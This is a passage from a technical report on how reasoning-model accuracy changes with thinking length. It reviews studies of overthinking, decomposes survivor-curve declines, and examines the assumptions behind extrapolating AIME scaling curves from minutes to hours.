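The researchers also tried to predict from the model's internal activity whether a chain would finish. After 50 tokens, their predictor ranked a random finishing chain above a random non-finishing one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is much too weak for deciding which chains to stop early. A rerun with a ceiling of 32,768 tokens and ordinary random sampling would be more useful for explaining the plateau, because it would show how many of the 87 chains needed more tokens and how many were stuck.

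## Where accuracy falls with more thinking, and whether the answers get worse

Several studies report that accuracy rises to a peak and then falls as thinking gets longer. The fall can mean that models abandon correct answers when they think for longer. It can also occur without any answer getting worse, if the scores at long and short lengths come from different problems or attempts. Users would have a reason to stop a model early for the sake of accuracy only if it were losing correct answers. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which testers set the thinking length and score the same problems at every length.

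### Forcing models past their own stopping point

In June 2025, *Does Thinking More Always Help?* reported such experiments on three small models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The tests were GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In one experiment, a program kept the model from stopping and added "Wait", and the researchers measured accuracy after each additional round. In another, the program held every chain to an exact length, from 256 to 16,384 tokens.

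The paper prints these values for the smallest model in the "Wait" experiment.

| Test | No forcing | Peak | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.2% (385 tokens) | 87.3% (1,100 tokens) | 70.3% (15,980 tokens) |
| MATH-500 | 83.2% (2,657 tokens) | about 84.7% (4,983 tokens) | 78.3% (16,109 tokens) |

GSM8K has 1,320 problems and MATH-500 has 500, so the falls of 17 and 6 points from peak accuracy are too large to be chance. Accuracy at each length is measured over all the problems, so the falls mean the model lost correct answers. But the longest chains were 41 times the model's normal length on GSM8K and six times on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, charts without printed values show a similar rise and fall for all three models, but the test has only 30 problems, so the length at which accuracy peaks is very uncertain.

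Holding a chain to an exact length can itself also cause errors. In one published example, a model asked to simplify √242 answered 11√2 after 256 thinking tokens and 2 after 2,048. The longer chain, as printed, breaks off at "242 = 2 *", just before the answer. It had already reached 11√2 several times, so the wrong answer probably comes from where the program stopped the model.

The paper's explanation for the rise and fall is that longer thinking makes a model's answers more varied. In its simplified model, answers are numbers drawn from a bell curve with variance σ², and the reward is another bell curve, with variance σᵣ², centered on the best answer. If d is the distance between the two centers, then

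average reward = exp( −d² / (2(σ² + σᵣ²)) ) / √( 2π(σ² + σᵣ²) )

When d is larger than σᵣ, the average reward rises until σ² reaches d² − σᵣ² and then falls. With d = 2 and σᵣ = 1, it climbs from 0.054 at σ² = 0 to 0.121 at σ² = 3, then drops to 0.039 at σ² = 99. Added randomness at first helps an off-target model hit the reward, but too much makes it miss. On this account, the early gains do not come from better reasoning.

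A mathematics test gives no credit for a close answer. If the answer to an AIME problem is 228, then 227 is as wrong as 3, and a model that scattered its wrong answers at random over a thousand possibilities would almost never hit the right one. To go from 82.2% to 87.3% on GSM8K, the 1.5B model had to fix at least 29% of its wrong answers, far more than random scatter could. The gain more likely came from real corrections, or from answers in a format that the grading program could read.

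As evidence for the explanation, the paper measures entropy, which is higher when a model's responses are more spread out. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 without forcing to 0.12 at peak accuracy and 3.0 at the longest length, where accuracy had fallen to 78%. For the answers alone to produce an entropy of 3.0, the wrong ones would have to be spread over more than a thousand values per problem. Much of the increase is therefore probably in the wording of the responses and not in the answers.

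The paper's practical advice is better supported. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, the 1.5B model scored 11.8 points below its normal score when it was forced to keep thinking, and 10.1 points above it with a majority vote over separate short chains.

### Tasks designed to mislead

A month later, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reported in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that accuracy on ordinary tests declined little with longer reasoning. The models they tested, which included Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed highly accurate on GSM8K and three other sets of arithmetic problems. They asked for longer reasoning in the prompt, used OpenAI's effort levels, or let the model choose its own length, but never blocked a model from stopping. The earlier 17-point fall on GSM8K therefore seems to depend on keeping a small model going long after it has finished.

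Gema and colleagues then built tasks on which longer reasoning would lower accuracy. One prompt consists of a statement that you have an apple and an orange, up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and a question about how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as the requested reasoning grew. o3's accuracy hardly changed. The researchers read the reasoning chains and found that models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant numbers and tried to use them.

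In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely prevented this.

These declines are real, since the same questions appear at every requested length. But accuracy can only fall on a question that a model answers perfectly without thinking, and AIME problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers. Gema and colleagues' logic puzzles, in which a model has to combine many clues to work out who has what, are much closer to contest mathematics. As the requested length increased on these puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved, while Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered.

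Gema and colleagues also let the models choose how long to think, drew five responses to each puzzle and ranked them from shortest to longest. In this test, accuracy fell clearly with length for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They suggest that a requested budget may keep a model from exploring aimlessly. Another explanation is that attempts that ran into trouble also ran longer. The same ambiguity affects all evidence from responses whose length the model chose.

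### Why correct chains tend to be shorter

Correct attempts tend to be shorter even when compared with other attempts at the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 responses per problem from four open models, dropped those that never finished thinking, and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table shows results for the model with the largest differences, Nvidia's LN-Super-49B, and the largest model, an updated DeepSeek-R1.

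| Model | Chain chosen | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | Shortest | 7,083 | 76.7% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| LN-Super-49B | Random | 12,270 | 58.8% | 51.3% | 33.0% |
| LN-Super-49B | Longest | 19,098 | 33.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Shortest | 12,750 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Random | 18,954 | 83.8% | 82.5% | 68.2% |
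| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Longest | 24,615 | 70.0% | 66.7% | 40.0% |

For LN-Super-49B, the shortest chain was right more than twice as often as the longest on both AIME sets. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the shortest chain did no better than a random one on the AIME, and only the longest did worse. The DeepSeek result is more consistent with a model that occasionally struggles and writes a lot before answering than with every extra token doing some harm.

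*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović et al., 2025) reported that average accuracy on AIME problems generally fell as thinking tokens increased. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* cites this finding.

Very short chains can also be less accurate. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) ranked ten responses per question by length for two 1.5B models on GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy peaked at the second-shortest response in two of the four model-dataset pairs, at the fourth-shortest in one and at the shortest in one, then fell as responses got longer. Incorrect responses on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, against fewer than 3,000 for correct ones. The limit was about 8,000, so many of the incorrect responses probably ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

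Hard problems still need long chains. Hassid and colleagues divided the contest problems into thirds by success rate. DeepSeek-R1-0528's correct chains averaged 13,000 tokens on the easiest third and 23,000 on the hardest, where its incorrect chains averaged 31,700. These incorrect chains also contained more backtracking, which the researchers measured by counting words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

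Longer chains can be less accurate than shorter ones even when longer thinking helps. Suppose that on 60% of attempts at a problem, a model starts with a good approach and reaches the right answer after 5,000 tokens. On the other 40%, it starts with a bad approach, abandons it for another and finishes after 15,000 tokens, with the right answer half the time. Accuracy is then 100% on the short chains, 50% on the long ones and 80% overall. If a tester stopped every chain at 5,000 tokens, the attempts that began badly would have no correct answer, and overall accuracy would fall to 60%.

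This correlation makes the accuracy curve misleading under rejection sampling, which generates new chains until one fits a length limit. When Muennighoff and colleagues tried it on s1, accuracy fell as the limit rose. In the example above, a limit of 5,000 tokens keeps only the attempts that began well, so accuracy is 100%. A limit of 15,000 keeps every attempt, and accuracy falls to 80%. With a token cap on the same chains, accuracy would instead rise from 60% to 80%.

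Picking the shortest of several finished chains can be useful whatever the reason for the correlation, but that doesn't show whether making a model think less would improve its answers. Hassid and colleagues came closest to testing this with a training experiment. They drew ten new chains for each of the 1,000 questions used to train s1, then trained a 32B model on either the shortest, a random or the longest chain for each question. Average accuracy on the three contests was 57.9%, 56.3% and 56.0%, respectively. These differences are much smaller than those in the table above, but the trained models' chain lengths also differed by only about 8%.

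### The April 2026 claim

*When More Thinking Hurts* makes the strongest claim about the AIME, that accuracy declines at long thinking lengths whether the model chooses the length or a program forces it. When the forced length rose from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, accuracy on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 fell from 55.8% to 54.9% for a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 47.6% to 45.8% for s1.

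The R1 model's accuracy falls by about half a problem out of 60. The paper describes one deterministic answer per problem at each budget, so every score should equal a whole number of correct answers, but 55.8% of 60 is 33.5. The scores must therefore average over something else, such as repeated runs. The paper also gives a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.4 points for the fall. One problem is worth 1.7 points, so an interval that narrow would require accuracy to drop by nearly the same small amount on almost every problem.

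The paper's other main evidence is a count of flips, meaning changes from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. It reports that flips to wrong answers become more common than flips to right ones beyond about 7,000 tokens. For a fixed set of problems,

change in number correct = flips to right − flips to wrong

Accuracy rose from 53.8% at 8,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000, so more answers must have flipped from wrong to right over that range than from right to wrong. But the paper lists 43 flips to right answers and 61 to wrong ones. The accuracy figures and the flip counts can't both be correct as described, so the crossover at 7,000 tokens is not reliable evidence of overthinking.

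The study also ran the R1 model on the AIME problems and MATH-500 without forcing, and grouped the 560 responses by length. Accuracy fell from 71.9% for responses below 4,000 tokens to 44.7% for those above 12,000. At long lengths, natural and forced chains had similar accuracy, which the paper takes as confirmation that forcing does not cause the decline. But harder problems are more common among the long natural chains, as in other groupings by natural length.

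These scores are also surprisingly low. They amount to about 309 correct responses. Even if all of these were on MATH-500, accuracy there would be only about 62%. The weaker model in the same study, s1, scored 93.0% on MATH-500 in the original s1 experiments.

The researchers read 80 cases in which a correct answer became wrong, and judged that in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. Models probably do this sometimes. But because the sample included only correct answers that became wrong, it can't show how often this happens, or whether more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

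### The survivor curve

A November 2026 reply, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026), separates the two causes of a falling curve. It starts from what this report calls a survivor curve, which is the accuracy at each budget computed only over the chains still running at that budget. To measure it, a program pauses each chain at regular intervals, makes the model answer in a side branch, and scores that answer. The original chain then continues, unaffected by the side branch.

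Let A(T) be 1 if the answer a chain gives at T tokens is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let avg[X | T] be the average of X over the chains still running at T. The survivor curve is M(T) = avg[A(T) | T], and for a later budget T′,

M(T′) − M(T) = ( avg[A(T′) | T′] − avg[A(T) | T′] ) + ( avg[A(T) | T′] − avg[A(T) | T] )

The middle terms cancel, so this holds for any data. The first bracket measures how the same chains' answers change between two budgets. The second measures how much accuracy changes at a fixed budget T when the chains that finish before T′ drop out.

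Suppose ten chains are running at 2,000 tokens, and four of them finish before 4,000.

| Chains | Number | Correct at 2,000 tokens | Correct at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish in between | 4 | 4 | No longer counted |
| Still running at 4,000 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Survivor accuracy | | 6 of 10, or 60% | 3 of 6, or 50% |

The survivor curve falls by 10 points, from 60% to 50%, even though accuracy among the six chains still running rises from 33.3% to 50%, a within-chain gain of 16.7 points. The curve falls because the four finished chains, which had correct answers, are no longer counted. Removing them lowers accuracy at 2,000 tokens from 60% to 33.3%, a composition effect of −26.7 points. If the finished chains are counted with their correct answers, accuracy over all ten rises from 60% to 70%.

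Zhou and colleagues measured both parts on the harder problems of MATH-500. They generated one chain per problem, capped at 4,096 tokens in most runs, and forced the model to answer every 512 tokens. They also tested more models and olympiad problems from OlympiadBench. The table gives some of their results in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the change within chains.

| Model and setting | Change in survivor curve | Within chains | Composition |
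|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 [2.1, 14.5] | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 [12.6, 27.9] | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 [9.3, 24.1] | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 [1.8, 16.6] | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 [5.6, 11.9] | −1.7 |
| 1.5B model on OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 [3.1, 11.8] | −11.7 |
| 1.5B model, 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 [−4.4, 21.8] | −36.5 |

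Except in the last row, the changes are from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. For the 7B model, the survivor curve fell by 4.4 points even though the chains still running gained 20.0 points. The curve fell only because the chains that finished early, which were mostly correct, dropped out of it. The 20.0 is the sum of the changes over four steps, each measured on the chains that survived that step, so no single group of chains gained 20 points.

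The gains within chains get smaller and less certain as thinking continues. In the last step before 4,096 tokens, accuracy changed by −0.7 points for the 1.5B model and +2.1 for the 7B model. Both intervals include zero, as does the interval for the run to 16,384 tokens. For these models, the results rule out a large loss within chains up to 4,096 tokens, but beyond that they are also consistent with no change or a modest loss.

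Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted chains by natural length, without forcing answers along the way. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points per additional 512 tokens for the 1.5B model and 8.6 for the 7B model. When they excluded chains that had reached the token cap, the drops shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points. Most of the apparent decline in accuracy with length therefore came from unfinished chains, as in many of the AIME results with token caps.

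### How often a correct answer gets lost

An average gain within chains can hide some losses. To decide whether stopping would help at a given point in a chain, one needs two probabilities:

gain from stopping = P(correct if the model answers now) − P(correct if it continues)

Zhou and colleagues call these probabilities the commitment and the verdict. Many early-stopping methods train a program to estimate only the verdict. Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but an immediate answer would have a 75% chance of being right for the first chain and a 25% chance for the second. Stopping would help the first chain and hurt the second, although their verdicts are the same. Tracking the estimated verdict over time doesn't help either. An accurate estimate already accounts for the likely effects of continuing, so on average it doesn't change, whether the chain is about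 to improve or go wrong.

To measure the gain directly, Zhou and colleagues took every chain of the 1.5B model that gave a correct answer at some checkpoint up to 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the chain ended. They sampled four new continuations from each of the 379 resulting starting points, and 96.4% of the continuations ended with the correct answer. Continuing therefore lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 5.2.

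The losses were concentrated in a few problems. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, and two or more lost it at only 13. In a separate run with eight chains per problem, ten of the 367 problems accounted for 40% of the chains that were right early and wrong at the end.

Even the 3.6 points may overstate the harm, since a forced answer can be a lucky guess. Zhou and colleagues had earlier used ordinary random sampling to draw 16 immediate answers at each of 12 of these places in the reasoning, all from chains that ended wrong, and only 80% of the answers were correct. At some of these places, the model had not really settled on the right answer, so it could hardly have abandoned it later.

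The 3.6 points also leave out the benefit of more thinking for chains that are wrong when the tester checks them. When Zhou and colleagues raised the cap for the 1.5B model from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the share of chains that had been right early and ended wrong rose from 2.5% to 3.3%, but overall accuracy rose from 75.7% to 80.9%. They also calculated the most that any stopping rule could gain, by using the answer key to stop each chain at its first correct checkpoint. This raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 for the 7B model but saved 39% of the tokens, so the main reason to stop these models early is to save tokens.

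### Declines that the reply does not explain

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the declining curves in earlier work largely reflect which chains are still running at each budget. That is a good explanation for survivor curves, and similar selection can explain much of the decline in curves sorted by natural length. It can't explain a decline when every chain is forced to every length, because all the chains are then still running at each budget. The second bracket of the identity is therefore zero, and any fall comes from changes within chains. This applies to the 17-point fall on GSM8K and the much less certain 0.9-point fall on the AIME. Their explanation also doesn't cover the fruit-counting task, where Claude Opus 4 got worse on the same questions when the prompt asked for more reasoning.

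No chain in the reply continued past its natural stop. The closest experiment inserted a sentence into 96 unfinished chains that already had a correct answer. The sentence began with "Wait", followed by a claim that an earlier step was wrong and an instruction to redo the solution. Afterward, 95.8% of continuations ended correctly, compared with 94.8% without the interruption. In a harsher version, the inserted text included a specific wrong answer. The model was then right 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when it could continue. A single false claim of an error in the middle of a chain therefore did not measurably reduce final accuracy, whereas repeated interruptions after the model had finished reduced it considerably on GSM8K.

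The reply is also limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues ran the largest in a compressed 4-bit form to fit on a consumer graphics card. Larger models may lose correct answers more or less often. The comparison of short and long chains from DeepSeek-R1-0528 can't settle this, because it doesn't show whether the long, incorrect chains ever contained the right answer.

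The reply has very little evidence on the AIME. Zhou and colleagues ran the 1.5B model four times on each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Only 12 of the 120 chains gave a correct answer at an early checkpoint, and none of those 12 later lost it. With so few chains, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 25%. About 88% of the chains were still running at the cap of 4,096 tokens, so the test gives no information about the range of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, where larger models do much of their reasoning on AIME problems.

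## What an extrapolation from minutes to hours assumes

Most AIME curves end at 32,768 tokens or earlier, after about five and a half minutes of generation at 100 tokens per second. Much longer runs are expensive and slow to test. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast from June 2025, Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, pointed out that a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks to evaluate. It is therefore tempting to measure a curve over minutes and extend it to hours. The argument for doing so has five premises:

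1. On contest mathematics, accuracy has risen steadily with the logarithm of the thinking budget.
2. The curve keeps the same form beyond the budgets tested.
3. A run lasting hours is simply more of the quantity on the horizontal axis.
4. The model can make use of that much thinking.
5. The gains carry over from contest problems to problems that need hours.

A forecast that starts from an AIME curve and extends to hours of work on hard problems depends on all five premises. None of the people quoted below set out the argument this way, and several doubt parts of it.

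### The case for extending the curve

Ord reads OpenAI's chart as showing that o1's accuracy rises in a nearly straight line over a hundredfold range of thinking compute, or 6.6 doublings. A trend that has lasted that long could well last another doubling or two. OpenAI wrote that o1's performance "consistently improves" with more time spent thinking, and that it was still investigating what limits the approach. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview from soon after the release, Brown said this kind of scaling was largely untapped and its ceiling was "a lot higher than a lot of people have appreciated". o1 was then thinking for a few minutes at a time, and Lightman's own programming tasks took longer than that. He suggested that following the trendline might let the model do more of them, but added "we'll see".

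Giambattista Parascandolo, another o1 researcher, gave a more general picture at an OpenAI event in October 2024. He described all problems as arranged on a disk, with easy ones at the center and different subjects in different directions. Each model covers a smaller disk in the middle. If thinking time is a third dimension, a reasoning model covers a cone, because it can solve more problems the longer it thinks. His example of thinking for a very long time was Andrew Wiles, who spent seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Parascandolo said models at the time could think for "at most, a couple of hours maybe", and the goal was to go far beyond that.

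*RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of Stanford lecture slides, cites the precedents of poker and Go, where programs became much stronger when they could search before each move. The slides also list how long OpenAI's systems have worked on a problem: seconds for o1, minutes for o3, hours for the model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and now days or weeks for scaffolds, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and pass results from one call to the next. A prediction in 2024 that useful thinking would stretch from minutes to hours would therefore have been right, but each step on the list came with a new model or new software around it. The list is good evidence that developers can lengthen useful thinking, but much weaker evidence that any one model's accuracy keeps rising as it thinks longer.

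ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect no ceiling. It describes o1's AIME curve as log-linear and says the only conceptual limit is decidability, meaning whether any procedure can settle the problem. This argument holds only if an external verifier can recognize the right answer. The article also reports that Ryan Greenblatt got the same kind of curve on ARC's visual puzzles by having GPT-4o write up to 2,048 programs per puzzle and checking them against the examples. Beating ARC by brute force would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, so a problem can be solvable in principle but impractical to solve.

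The forum post *Test time compute scaling for OpenAI o1 is a huge deal* makes the boldest extrapolation. It calls the upper bound "unbounded" and describes a hypothetical run of 100,000 seconds. At 100 tokens per second, that is 10 million tokens, about nine doublings beyond 20,000. The post says that extra time soon became worthless with GPT-4, so even this extrapolation depends on o1 being a different kind of model.

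### From 20,000 tokens to 1.62 million

On many contests, accuracy has risen with the logarithm of the thinking budget, though seldom in as straight a line as o1's. Some of the rise occurs because higher token caps let more chains of thought finish, and this gain stops once every chain has room to finish. If the line is straight only because the budgets needed to solve each problem are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, accuracy stops rising once the model has solved every problem it can.

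To see how far hours are from the data, take a run of 4.5 hours, half the time that the USA Mathematical Olympiad allows for its six proofs:

4.5 × 3,600 seconds × 100 tokens per second = 1,620,000 tokens

log₂(1,620,000 / 20,000) = log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3 doublings

At o1's rate of about 9 points per doubling, 6.3 doublings would add 57 points, so any model that scores above 43% with 20,000 tokens would pass 100%. The number of doublings also depends on the model's speed. The same run is 5.3 doublings beyond 20,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, and 9.6 at 939, the fastest speed in Artificial Analysis's comparison. Equal steps on a logarithmic axis also get ever more expensive, as Ord stresses in an essay for Forethought, and the 6.3 doublings multiply the cost by 81.

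A single chain of 1.62 million tokens would also exceed most current limits. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models for the UK's AI Security Institute, and the smallest context window was 200,000 tokens. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) had four models write olympiad proofs, using software that compresses the earlier text when it reaches 900,000 tokens.

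| Limit | Tokens | Time at 100 tokens per second | Limits needed for 4.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cap for open reasoning models | 32,768 | 5.5 minutes | 49 |
| Output limit in the eight-model AIME 2026 test | 128,000 | 21 minutes | 13 |
| Smallest context window in McFadyen and colleagues | 200,000 | 33 minutes | 8 |
| Context DeepSeek uses at maximum effort | 384K | 66 minutes | 4 |
| Compression point in Hasan and colleagues | 900,000 | 2.5 hours | 1.8 |

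### Three points and three curves

Suppose a model scores 50%, 65% and 78% on the AIME with 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 thinking tokens. A straight line through these points has a slope of 14 points per doubling. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis and levels off at a ceiling:

A(T) = c / (1 + (m/T)ˢ)

In this formula, c is the ceiling, m is the number of tokens at which accuracy reaches half the ceiling, and s is the steepness. The best fit has m near 4,000 and s near 0.91 if the ceiling is 100%, and m near 3,400 and s near 1.19 if it is 90%.

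| Thinking tokens | Measured | Straight line | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 50% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| 8,000 | 65% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 66.1% |
| 16,000 | 78% | 78.3% | 77.9% | 77.7% |
| 32,000 | | 92.3% | 86.9% | 84.1% |
| 128,000 | | 120.3% | 95.9% | 88.8% |
| 1,024,000 | | 162.3% | 99.4% | 89.9% |

The straight line predicts an impossible 162% at 1,024,000 tokens. The two logistic curves predict about 99% and 90%, and both pass within about a point of every measurement. An AIME score is much noisier than that, so the measurements aren't precise enough to choose between them. Doubling the budget again to 32,000 tokens wouldn't help much, because the two predictions would still differ by less than one problem. The choice matters in practice because the higher curve implies that the model eventually solves almost every problem, while the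 lower one implies that a tenth of the problems stay unsolved however long it thinks.

Both logistic curves can only rise, so fitting either one assumes that more thinking never lowers accuracy. The evidence for a decline on the AIME is weak, but *When More Thinking Hurts* reports a peak in accuracy at 12,000 tokens for two models.

Researchers who predict the effects of training compute have more experience with this problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve with an estimated ceiling, because such fits proved more stable than power laws. Each data point averages 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems, which gives far more precise scores than an AIME set can. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both a straight line and an S-shaped curve, on a logarithmic axis, as approximations to the same training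 process. Both approximations hold only near the range where they were derived. How well the fitted curves predicted later performance depended on the training data and the test.

Extrapolation can work over moderate distances. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times as much training compute as those in the fit, with an average error below 3 points. That fit covered a 2,000-fold range of compute. In the example above, the fit covers a fourfold range and the prediction goes 64 times beyond it. Accuracy may also change differently with thinking than with training compute, so the paper's result is only a rough guide.

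Brown has proposed a similar approach for thinking. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he says that performance over 100 million tokens improves gradually and visibly rather than in a sudden jump, so evaluators could measure it up to some budget and extrapolate. He adds that there is little research on this and that the only way to be sure what a model can do in a month is to run it for a month. The abstract of Brown's talk, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, recommends publishing curves of performance against compute instead of single scores. METR (2026) similarly says that a score at one fixed budget is enough for most purposes only if the curve reliably levels off early.

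### What fills the extra hours

An AIME curve usually describes one uninterrupted chain of thought, but runs of a million tokens or more are usually built differently. McFadyen and colleagues gave models budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens, but in their main experiment each call to the model allowed only 16,000 tokens of reasoning. When the accumulated text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. On some tests the models could run code, and they could submit an answer up to 999 times. In one condition they also learned whether each submission was correct.

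These budgets also count different tokens. McFadyen and colleagues include the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. If a model rereads 100,000 tokens of earlier work at each call and adds 1,000 new ones, a budget of 10 million tokens allows about 99 calls and 99,000 new tokens. Such a run could contain less thinking than one AIME attempt with a limit of 128,000 tokens. Plotting both budgets on the same axis would overstate the amount of new text in the longer run about a hundredfold.

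Hasan and colleagues count only output tokens, up to 1.6 million, which almost exactly matches the count for the 4.5-hour run. The models alternated between criticizing a proof and revising it, and they too could run code. A higher score at the largest budget could come from the longer reasoning, the repeated criticism or the code, and the token total doesn't distinguish between them.

The scoring also differs. Both studies count a run as successful once it produces a correct answer or proof, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. That makes sense where a checker can pick out the correct version, but it means the measured success rate can't fall as the run continues. Pass@1 on the AIME counts only the final answer, so accuracy can fall with more thinking if the model abandons correct answers.

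According to Brown's slides, a chain of thought is inherently serial, so the wait eventually becomes a bottleneck. Ten copies of a model working for four hours may use as many tokens as one 40-hour chain, but no step can build on more than four hours of earlier work unless the copies exchange results.

### Whether a model can use the time

Proponents agree that some models can't benefit from more thinking time. Parascandolo said that GPT-2, given months to think, would still solve roughly the same problems it could solve in milliseconds. On Latent Space, Brown compared such models to a pigeon, which wouldn't get better at chess if it thought for a thousand years. A model needs some ability before thinking helps, and the ability it needs to benefit from a few minutes may not be enough for it to benefit from several hours.

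The extrapolation also assumes that a model keeps working when it has more time. Gemini-3-Flash left most of the largest token limit it was given on AIME unused, so a limit of a million tokens would probably have made no difference. On harder tasks, a model that stops early can miss a correct answer. Muse Spark 1.2, one of the models that Hasan and colleagues tested, ended 38 of 171 proof attempts on its own without ever producing a valid proof.

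Even for a model that keeps going, success in short runs may not be enough to predict success in long ones. Hasan and colleagues divide the work into finding a workable strategy and carrying it out. They measure compute in blocks of 200,000 output tokens. If pₖ is the chance that the model first finds a strategy in block k, and e(j) the chance that it can complete the proof within j blocks of finding one, then

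success within K blocks = p₁e(K) + p₂e(K − 1) + … + pₖe(1), with k = K in the last term

The three hypothetical problems in the table below all have a 10% success rate after one block. For each problem, a model that hasn't found a strategy yet has the same chance of finding one in every block.

| Problem | Finds a strategy, per block | Completes it within 1, 2 and 3 blocks | Solved after 1 block | After 2 | After 8 |
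|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard idea, short proof | 10% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 10% | 19% | 57% |
| Easier idea, long proof | 50% | 20%, 60%, 100% | 10% | 35% | 99% |
| Easier idea, proof often fails | 50% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 10% | 15% | 20% |

Someone who knew only the 10% could not tell whether eight blocks would solve the problem 20% or 99% of the time. Hasan and colleagues estimated the second part separately by giving the models a correct strategy in at most 25 words and measuring how often they completed the proof. Extrapolating from short runs alone worked well for two GPT models, which usually finished within one block when they had the strategy. It worked less well for Claude Opus 4.8, which often needed longer. The short runs in this study were ten times as long as a 20,000-token AIME chain, so the successful extrapolations don't show that AIME-length runs would be enough to extrapolate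 from.

### Why contest scores say little about harder problems

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on AIME 2026 was nearly perfect, so several more hours of thinking could barely have raised it, however much they helped the model with harder problems. A harder test could measure whether the extra hours help.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, shows how this works. It places test-takers and problems on a common scale. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

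P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

If a model's ability rises by 0.63 with each doubling of thinking, its accuracy on a contest test follows the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. On a harder test, the same model starts at 1% accuracy.

| Thinking tokens | Contest test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 16,000 | 78% | 3% |
| 64,000 | 93% | 11% |
| 256,000 | 98% | 31% |
| 1,024,000 | 99% | 61% |

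From 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the score rises by 28 points on the contest test and by 2 on the harder test. From 64,000 to 1,024,000 tokens, it rises by 7 points on the contest test and by 50 on the harder one. If ability instead stopped improving at 64,000 tokens, the model would solve about two fewer problems out of 30 on the contest test and about 15 fewer on the harder test. Accuracy can therefore rise steeply on easy problems while barely changing on hard ones, and can level off on easy problems while still improving greatly on hard ones.

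The extrapolation assumes that thinking raises ability equally for every type of problem, which is unlikely. *GIM* (2026) measures the gain from each increase in thinking level on an ability scale. On spatial and intuitive problems, the average gain was 0.42 from low to medium and about 0.12 from medium to high. On logical problems, it was 0.31 and then 0.26, and on constraint-satisfaction problems, 0.17 and then 0.21. The steps may represent different numbers of tokens, so these gains don't give a slope per doubling, but we clearly can't use the gain from one step to estimate the gain from the next for every type of problem.

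Brown describes two extremes on No Priors. A Sudoku solver can try random numbers and check the result, so with enough time any model will succeed. A model that doesn't know when Abraham Lincoln was born won't remember after a week of thought. AIME problems are closer to Sudoku because they contain all the information needed, though the model can't always recognize a right answer. Research problems can require unfamiliar facts, a new idea, or a long proof that one undetected error would ruin. Contest problems have short solutions and test these things much less.

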